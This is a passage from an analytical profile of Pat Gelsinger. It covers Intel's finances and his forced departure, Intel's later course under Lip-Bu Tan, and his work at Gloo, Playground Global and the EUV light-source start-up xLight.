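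Intel won the largest grant but had to wait for it. The government announced a provisional award of up to $8.5 billion in March 2024 and signed the final agreement, for $7.86 billion, on 26 November, five days before Gelsinger left. It reduced the sum because Intel was also receiving about $3 billion to make chips for the military. The final grant equaled about 8 percent of Intel's capital spending over his four years, and Intel had received none of it when it was building fastest. The tax credit was worth more because it grew with each dollar Intel spent.

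### Results

| Year | Revenue | Capital spending | Foundry operating loss | Net profit or loss | Share price at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $79.0 billion | $18.7 billion | $5.1 billion | $19.9 billion | $51.50 |
| 2022 | $63.1 billion | $24.8 billion | $5.2 billion | $8.0 billion | $26.43 |
| 2023 | $54.2 billion | $25.8 billion | $7.0 billion | $1.7 billion | $50.25 |
| 2024 | $53.1 billion | $23.9 billion | $13.4 billion | −$18.8 billion | $20.05 |

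Intel's revenue fell by a third from 2021 to 2024. Part of the reason was that 2021 sales had been unusually high, because people working from home were buying more PCs. But AMD was also taking server customers from Intel, and from 2023 those customers were spending heavily on Nvidia's GPUs.

In 2024 Intel changed its accounts so that its fabs charged its product divisions roughly what an outside foundry would, and it recalculated earlier years on the same basis. Most of the foundry losses therefore came from making Intel's own chips at uncompetitive cost, which the product divisions' profits had hidden in the old accounts. The 2024 loss also includes about $3 billion in write-downs and faster depreciation, mostly on Intel 7 equipment.

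Intel kept paying dividends while it built factories. It cut the dividend by two-thirds in February 2023 and suspended it from the last quarter of 2024. From the start of 2021 until the suspension, it paid out about $16 billion, twice the value of its CHIPS grant.

On 1 August 2024 Gelsinger announced that Intel would cut 15 percent of its staff, about 15,000 people, and save $10 billion. The shares fell 26 percent the next day. Qualcomm reportedly considered a takeover (Fortune, 2024). In the third quarter Intel lost $16.6 billion, the largest quarterly loss in its history, though most of it came from accounting write-downs. Capital Brief says the share price fell 60 percent under Gelsinger, which is correct measured from the day he took over. It fell about 55 percent from the day before Intel announced his appointment, which is the fairer comparison because the shares jumped on the news.

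Gaudi, Intel's chip for training and running AI models, did little to help. Intel had acquired it with the Israeli start-up Habana Labs in 2019, ten years after giving up on Larrabee. In 2024 Gelsinger forecast more than $500 million of Gaudi sales for the year. On 31 October he told investors that Intel would miss the target, and blamed the changeover from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that customers found hard to use. Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $115 billion in its fiscal year to January 2025, so even $500 million of Gaudi sales would have been less than half a percent of Nvidia's total.

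### The departure

Intel (2024) announced on 2 December that Gelsinger had retired from the company and stepped down from its board the day before. Finance chief David Zinsner and Michelle Johnston Holthaus, who ran the main product business, became interim co-chief executives. Gelsinger called the day "bittersweet" in the announcement and did not mention a dispute.

The same day, Bloomberg's *Intel CEO Forced Out by Board Frustrated With Slow Progress* (2024) gave a different account, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It said that Gelsinger had met the board the previous week to discuss Intel's progress in regaining market share and narrowing Nvidia's lead. The directors had lost confidence in his plans and told him he could retire or be removed. Several outlets repeated this story, and Gould's (2024) version in Fortune is the same Bloomberg report, so these articles add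 little evidence. Reuters, however, reported the same ultimatum from its own source.

The circumstances support the press reports. Intel had no successor ready and formed a search committee only when Gelsinger left. Under the separation agreement Intel filed with the SEC, he received 18 months' salary and one and a half times his target bonus, about $7 million together, plus most of his 2024 bonus. Companies usually pay severance like this when they end an executive's employment. Gelsinger also had two new jobs within four months. "Retired" is formally correct, since he chose that option, but it leaves out why he had to choose.

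Gelsinger has since said that he wanted to stay and finish the plan. He has also said that Intel was in worse condition than he had realised when he returned, and that it had delivered no product on schedule in the previous five years. If so, he had little reason to expect the same organisation to deliver five process nodes in four years.

### Cut short, or badly sequenced?

Gelsinger's defenders argue that the board judged a long project too early. Developing a node, building a fab for it and winning a customer with a chip ready for production takes more than four years. He left about a year before 18A reached volume production, when Intel had already spent most of the money. The board itself claimed "significant progress in regaining manufacturing competitiveness" in the statement carried by IndustryWeek's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger Retires, Steps Down From Board* (2024).

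His critics disagree about what went wrong. Meyer (2024) argues in *How Intel’s unresolved identity crisis ended a star CEO’s career* that the fundamental problem was that Intel had never settled what kind of company it should be. A month before Gelsinger's departure, former directors said the only way to save Intel was to separate its fabs from its design business so that competitors would trust the fabs, as Brice (2024) reported in *A month before Intel CEO’s surprise exit, former board members warned*.

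Other critics accept the plan but object to the order of its steps. Gelsinger committed Intel to building factories in Ohio and Magdeburg within 13 months of taking over, before any of the new EUV nodes had produced a chip for sale and while PC demand was unusually high. Intel's workforce grew by about 11,000 in 2022, the year its revenue fell by a fifth, and the company then had to make deeper cuts. A slower start in Ohio and Germany would have done Intel little harm, since it did not need either site by 2025.

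### Intel under Lip-Bu Tan

Lip-Bu Tan, a veteran chip investor who had left Intel's board in August 2024 after reported disagreements over the company's size and culture, became chief executive in March 2025. In July he told staff there would be "no more blank checks". He cancelled the planned Magdeburg factory, slowed construction in Ohio again and made further investment depend on customers' commitments. But he kept design and manufacturing together and continued with the 18A process. In effect he kept Gelsinger's strategy but sought customers before building capacity, rather than after, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the strategy itself was the mistake.

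Tan was less sure about selling 18A to outsiders. He considered reserving it for Intel's own chips but changed his mind after other companies showed interest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers*. On 18 November 2026 he announced that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. The customer, which he did not name, will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered small-scale trial production in June (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Intel has not disclosed the volume or the production date, so outsiders cannot yet estimate the revenue, as 박 (2026) pointed out in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보*.

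The word "first" is puzzling. Stan notes that the Japanese designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and that Intel did not explain the discrepancy. Under Gelsinger, Intel also announced plans to make 18A chips for Microsoft and Amazon. If Tan's count is right, those plans had not become firm production orders two years later. Microsoft expanded its business with Intel on the day of Tan's announcement, but the new part of the deal covers packaging, in which Intel joins several chips into one unit (Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*).

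Tan also needed money. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion. CHIPS money that the government had awarded but not yet paid made up $5.7 billion of this, and the rest came from the military programme. Intel's shareholders gave up about a tenth of the company for funds that Gelsinger had negotiated as grants and contract payments. The government can also buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel's share of the foundry business falls below 51 percent, which discourages the separation that the former directors wanted. SoftBank invested $2 billion and Nvidia $5 billion in the same period, and Intel credited all three investments with strengthening its balance sheet.

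Revenue for 2025 was flat at $52.9 billion. Demand then rose sharply, because data centres that run AI agents need many ordinary processors alongside their GPUs. *Intel's blowout quarter wins over the bulls* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Intel's market value had more than tripled between the start of 2026 and July. That rise put the shares well above their price when Gelsinger took over. In August Intel sold new shares worth $23 billion, or $20 billion in some reports. The larger figure probably includes the extra 15 percent that underwriters can usually buy.

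On 29 October 2026, Intel reported that third-quarter revenue had risen 21 percent to $16.5 billion and data-centre sales had risen 78 percent to $7.3 billion (Blackwood (2026), in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*). Net profit fell 18 percent to $3.3 billion, but the year-earlier figure had included a large gain from the sale of 51 percent of Altera, a chip business Intel bought in 2015. Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of only $15 billion to $16 billion because PC sales were falling, and its shares dropped 23 percent in after-hours trading (Takahashi (2026), in *Intel hits targets in Q3 but stock falls 23%*).

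Tan told investors that Intel could not make enough server processors to meet demand. The shortage helps the case for Gelsinger's fabs, though he had built them for foundry customers and PC growth and had not predicted a rush for processors to run AI agents. It also shows that Intel executed poorly. According to *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026), Tan attributed the shortage partly to yield problems (yield is the share of usable chips) and slow production on Intel 3, a node that Gelsinger had scheduled to be ready in 2023. The other two causes he gave were an industry-wide shortage of packaging materials and an explosion that killed two workers and closed a fab in Israel.

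Intel has cut the cost of 18A by 40 percent, but its foundry business still lost $1.9 billion in the quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). At that rate it would lose $7.6 billion in a year, a little over half its 2024 loss. The foundry's quarterly revenue was $6.7 billion. Sales between Intel's divisions, nearly all of them by the foundry, came to $6.3 billion, which leaves roughly $400 million, or 6 percent, from outside customers five and a half years after Gelsinger opened the fabs to them.

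## Gloo and Playground Global since 2025

### Two new jobs

When Gelsinger left Intel under pressure from its board, he had no new job waiting for the first time in his career. In More Than Moore's *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger (2026)*, he recalls what felt like 100 meetings in 100 days about work in venture capital, private equity, government and universities, and about several chief executive posts. On 24 March 2025 he became executive chair and head of technology at Gloo, and two days later he became a general partner at Playground Global. He splits his time between the two.

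He already knew Gloo well, as an investor and as chairman of its board. Its co-founder and chief executive, Scott Beck, phoned him "less than two seconds" after Intel announced his departure, he told Albertson (2026), in *Faith Tech*. Some press reports say he joined Gloo's board in 2018, but Gloo (2026) gives August 2016 in its SEC proxy statement. The earlier date also fits better with Beck's statement in the announcement of the new role (Gloo, 2025) that Gelsinger had been a director for almost 10 years, though the time since August 2016 was eight years and seven months. Gelsinger therefore joined the board while running VMware and stayed on it throughout his time as Intel's chief executive.

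### What Gloo sells

Gloo, based in Boulder, Colorado, sells mainly to churches and to larger Christian organisations that serve them, such as ministries and universities. Gloo's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for a share sale, describes the products below.

| Product | Main customers | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Gloo Workspace | Churches | Tools for writing content and messaging members, and a chatbot that answers from the church's own material |
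| Gloo 360 | Larger ministries and nonprofits | Gloo's engineers modernise and run their computer systems |
| Gloo Media Network | Organisations seeking donors or an audience | Advertising, fundraising and research |
| Outreach | Churches | A marketplace for supplies and services |
| Gloo AI Studio | Software developers | Components for building AI products |

Subscriptions brought in 18 percent of Gloo's revenue in the year to January 2026, or about $17 million. The rest came from advertising and marketing, marketplace sales and project work, so Gloo earns more as an agency and contractor than as a software company. Gloo counted more than 140,000 churches and ministry leaders on its platform in July 2025, but Workspace has a free tier, so many of these users may pay nothing. Large customers matter more to its revenue. By September 2026, more than 30 had contracts worth at least $1 million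 a year, and one had passed $10 million.

Gelsinger directly oversees product, engineering and sales strategy for Gloo's AI products, Workspace, Media Network and Gloo 360. He also advises the companies Gloo has bought or invested in. But Beck holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so Gelsinger's position depends on Beck more than on the other directors.

### How the AI products work

Gloo builds its AI products on general language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and on open models, which anyone can download and run. At first the open models included a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Gloo adds its own data, search tools and restrictions to the models.

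Gloo's software transcribes a church's sermons, labels them by topic and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a member asks the church's chatbot about baptism, for example, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and sends them to the language model with the question. The model uses these passages to write an answer with citations. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the underlying model unchanged, so Gloo can replace one supplier's model with another's. Gloo also uses guardrails to steer the model away from answers that the company considers harmful or theologically unsound.

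Gelsinger has claimed that leading models quote scripture correctly only 60 to 70 percent of the time, and that Gloo's product always does. The claim about Gloo is plausible if its software copies each verse from a stored Bible instead of relying on the model's memory. The figure for other models depends on which models are tested and how strict the test is. For example, a model that mixes the wording of two translations fails a word-for-word test even if it gets the meaning right.

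In a survey that Gloo publicised in 2026, concern about misinterpretation was widespread among pastors, but only 5 percent thought AI should avoid contested scripture. Gelsinger is more worried that Christians will avoid AI. In an October 2025 speech, reported in Christianity Daily's *Pat Gelsinger Calls Christians to Harness AI* (2025), he urged them to make it "a force for good in this era".

Gloo also runs the Flourishing AI Initiative, which develops benchmarks for how AI models handle faith, meaning and values. Its idea of flourishing covers spirituality, relationships, purpose, finances, health, character and contentment, and draws on a Harvard, Baylor and Gallup study of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. The benchmark results influence Gloo's products and its choice of outside models. Gloo has a commercial interest in these results because it sells products built to the standards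 it helps set.

### Why he welcomed DeepSeek

In January 2025, technology shares plunged after DeepSeek released a chatbot that reportedly matched ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. Investors feared that AI would need fewer expensive chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Gelsinger expected the opposite, because lower prices had historically expanded the computing market. If the cost of an answer falls to a tenth and people ask for 20 times as many, total spending doubles. In *Wisdom* (Gelsinger, 2025), he linked this argument to the Jevons effect, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption.

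Gelsinger also admired DeepSeek's engineering. The company had limited hardware, so its engineers studied that hardware in detail and fitted their algorithms to it instead of relying on layers of general-purpose software. Because DeepSeek had published its model, a small company like Gloo could run and adapt it without depending on OpenAI.

### Gloo's growth and losses

Gloo listed on the Nasdaq in November 2025. It had sought a valuation of nearly $900 million, according to iTiger's *Gloo, with former Intel CEO Gelsinger as tech head*. The figures below come from the July 2026 prospectus and, for the latest quarter, from the results Gloo (2026) published in September. Adjusted EBITDA, Gloo's preferred measure of profit, leaves out interest, tax, depreciation, employees' pay in shares and several other costs.

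| Period | Revenue | Net loss | Adjusted EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $23.2 million | $85.8 million | −$43.3 million |
| Year to January 2026 | $94.7 million | $158.7 million | −$74.3 million |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $41.5 million | $17.1 million | −$11.5 million |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $46.6 million | $21.2 million | −$8.3 million |

Gloo's revenue quadrupled in the year to January 2026, but about 56 percent of it, or $53 million, came from acquisitions. The remaining $42 million was about 1.8 times the previous year's revenue. Even that increase may overstate how well Gloo's own products did, because 88 percent of the previous year's revenue came through Outreach, one of the companies Gloo has acquired or invested in. The year before that, most of Gloo's revenue came from one advertising campaign, He Gets Us.

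Gloo has continued to buy companies, announcing five acquisitions since its listing, including the fundraising firm Westfall Group, the outsourcing firm Cedarstone and the part of the software contractor Midwestern Interactive that it did not already own. It forecasts revenue of $200 million for the year to January 2027, a little over twice the previous year's, but did not say in its September results how much of the increase would come from these purchases.

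About a third of the loss in the year to January 2026 came from interest and other financing charges. The operating loss alone was $108.2 million, more than Gloo's revenue. In the prospectus, Gloo warned that it might not be able to stay in business unless it became profitable or raised more money, and disclosed continuing weaknesses in its financial controls. It had $33 million in cash at the end of April 2026. In July it proposed to sell 7 million new shares, and Gelsinger, Beck and other directors indicated they might buy at least $6 million worth.

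Gloo answers doubts about its finances by pointing to three consecutive quarters of improvement in adjusted EBITDA, and it expects a profit on that measure in the quarter to January 2027. It could meet that target and still report a net loss, since its net loss in the quarter to July was $12.9 million larger than its adjusted EBITDA loss. The net loss had also grown since the previous quarter. Gloo will publish its next results on 8 December (Gloo, 2026).

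Investors have become less optimistic about Gloo. Its shares had fallen to $4.44 by 2 July 2026, and a large shareholder sold some at $3.09 on 4 September (Wallace, 2026, *Gloo (NASDAQ:GLOO) Major Shareholder Financial For Luthera Thrivent Sells 5,500 Shares*). Renaissance Capital's *Gloo Holdings* lists a similar price, $3.11, and a fall of 61.8 percent since the listing, which implies an offer price of about $8. At $3.09, the 80.6 million shares outstanding in April would be worth about $249 million.

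### Playground Global

Gelsinger is a general partner at Playground Global, a venture capital firm that invests in young companies, many of them working on difficult hardware. General partners choose the companies, buy shares in them with money that comes mostly from outside investors, known as limited partners, and try to make the companies more valuable before selling the shares. Gelsinger is deeply involved with about 10 companies and sits on the boards of most of them.

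Gelsinger asks whether a company's technology works, how it will reach a large market and whether its leaders can build a business. He helps companies reach that market by phoning chief executives he knows, so that a junior employee does not end up evaluating an important product. He also coaches founders on leadership, presentations and sales. He prefers companies that can prove the critical steps with about $50 million before they need billions, and is less keen on nuclear fusion because he thinks the proof alone would cost $10 billion. He says the hardest part of the job is not being in direct control.

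Many of Playground's companies are trying to make AI cheaper to run. Gelsinger thinks inference, the work a trained model does to answer a request, must become 10,000 times better. He says he "pulled out" this number, based on a rough comparison with the energy, computing and cost of internet search, so it is more of a slogan than a forecast. Playground's investments include NextSilicon, whose chips rearrange their connections to suit the program they are running, and Snowcap, which is developing superconducting chips that work a few degrees above absolute zero.

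Gelsinger's old test for challengers to x86 was a tenfold improvement. He predicts that Snowcap's chips will become 1,000 times more energy-efficient, which would easily pass that test, but the comparison has to include the energy needed to cool them. He expects the first commercial uses in two to three years, well before any use in AI data centres. He balances projects like this with others that should pay off sooner, such as PowerLattice, which works on delivering power to chips.

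### xLight and a new light source for chipmaking

Gelsinger is also executive chair of xLight, a Playground company founded in 2021 that wants to replace the light source in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical to mark out the circuits. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

Today each EUV scanner makes its own light. A laser strikes droplets of tin and turns them into plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. The process also splatters tin inside the machine. Gelsinger says current sources produce 500 to 600 watts and that the industry recently announced a 1,000-watt source.

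In a free-electron laser, a particle accelerator drives electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side and give off light as they turn. That light gradually pushes the electrons into bunches, which then emit in step and produce a much stronger beam. Operators can change the beam's wavelength by adjusting the electrons' energy or the magnets. xLight (2026) plans to build each laser outside the fab and share its light among up to 16 scanners. Gelsinger expects the equivalent of more than 2,000 watts.

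More power would reduce random errors in the pattern. Light arrives as separate particles, called photons, and the number that hit a given spot varies by about the square root of the average. A spot that should receive 100 photons will typically get about 10 too many or too few, an error of 10 percent. With 400 photons the typical error is 20, or 5 percent, so four times the power could halve the relative error in the same exposure time. A chipmaker could instead use the extra power to expose wafers faster. Gelsinger has said that xLight could raise wafer output by 30 to 40 percent and make the light source ten times more efficient, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Finalizes $150M CHIPS Award for xLight to Advance Next-Generation EUV Lithography* (2026). But conventional sources are improving too, and xLight would have only about twice the power of a 1,000-watt source.

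Gelsinger also expects factories to use light with a wavelength below 13.5 nanometres within a decade. Ian Cutress, who interviewed him for More Than Moore, doubted this and accepted a bet. At half the wavelength, each photon carries twice the energy, so the same power provides half as many photons and random errors get worse. Chipmakers would also need new mirrors, because those in today's scanners reflect light of 13.5 nanometres. Gelsinger responds that the laser will supply far more photons and that researchers will find new materials.

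Cutress also raised the cost of adoption. Chipmakers once developed equipment for 450-millimetre wafers, then abandoned it because converting the industry would have cost too much. To avoid that problem, xLight plans to own the lasers and sell "photons as a service", so that fabs pay for light much as they pay for electricity. This would spare chipmakers the initial expense, but xLight would have to raise the money itself. One laser failure could also stop all 16 scanners that share it, so fabs would need a backup.

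In December 2025, xLight and the US Commerce Department signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to $150 million under the CHIPS and Science Act, which Gelsinger had lobbied for while at Intel. In return, the department would receive $150 million of xLight's shares (*xLight to Receive $150M Under CHIPS Act*, 2025). This could make the government xLight's largest shareholder, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (Bowden, 2025).

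The Commerce Department finalized the full $150 million on 2 June 2026, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). Neither the government nor xLight mentioned the shares when announcing the award. The money will help pay for a prototype in Albany, New York, and xLight aims to produce its first wafers by 2028. The company must still show that the laser can run reliably enough for a factory.

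### The argument about jobs

In September 2026 Gelsinger and Naveen Rao, who runs the AI start-up Unconventional AI, published an article titled *We've seen Silicon Valley move fast and break things*. They argue that every earlier technology created more jobs than it destroyed and that AI will probably do the same. Playground has invested in Rao's company, as a note above the article discloses, so both men would profit from wider acceptance of AI.

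They support the argument with examples from their own work. At Intel, robot dogs took over the dangerous job of checking pipes for gas leaks, and some of the technicians who had done it went on to manage the robots. Rao's company designed a chip in six months without a dedicated team, yet it cannot hire people fast enough. The Intel example shows that some workers found better jobs, but not how many jobs the fabs gained or lost overall. Rao's company is a growing start-up worth $4.5 billion, so its need for staff is weak evidence about older companies that use AI to do the same work with fewer people.

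Gelsinger and Rao also point to shortages of workers. More than 11,000 Americans turn 65 every day, health care is growing, and data centre construction is short of about 350,000 workers. AI is directly responsible only for the construction jobs, which may not last once building slows. Displaced workers could fill the other shortages if they can retrain and move. People had decades to do that with past technologies, but Gelsinger and Rao expect the AI transition to take only a few years.

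Gloo's plans are harder to reconcile with the article. Two months earlier, Gloo told investors in its prospectus that it was taking over work from customers' staff where AI could do it better, and that this would give it access to customers' "significantly larger labor budgets". Customers might spend the savings on other staff, but Gloo presented lower labour costs as a reason to buy its services.
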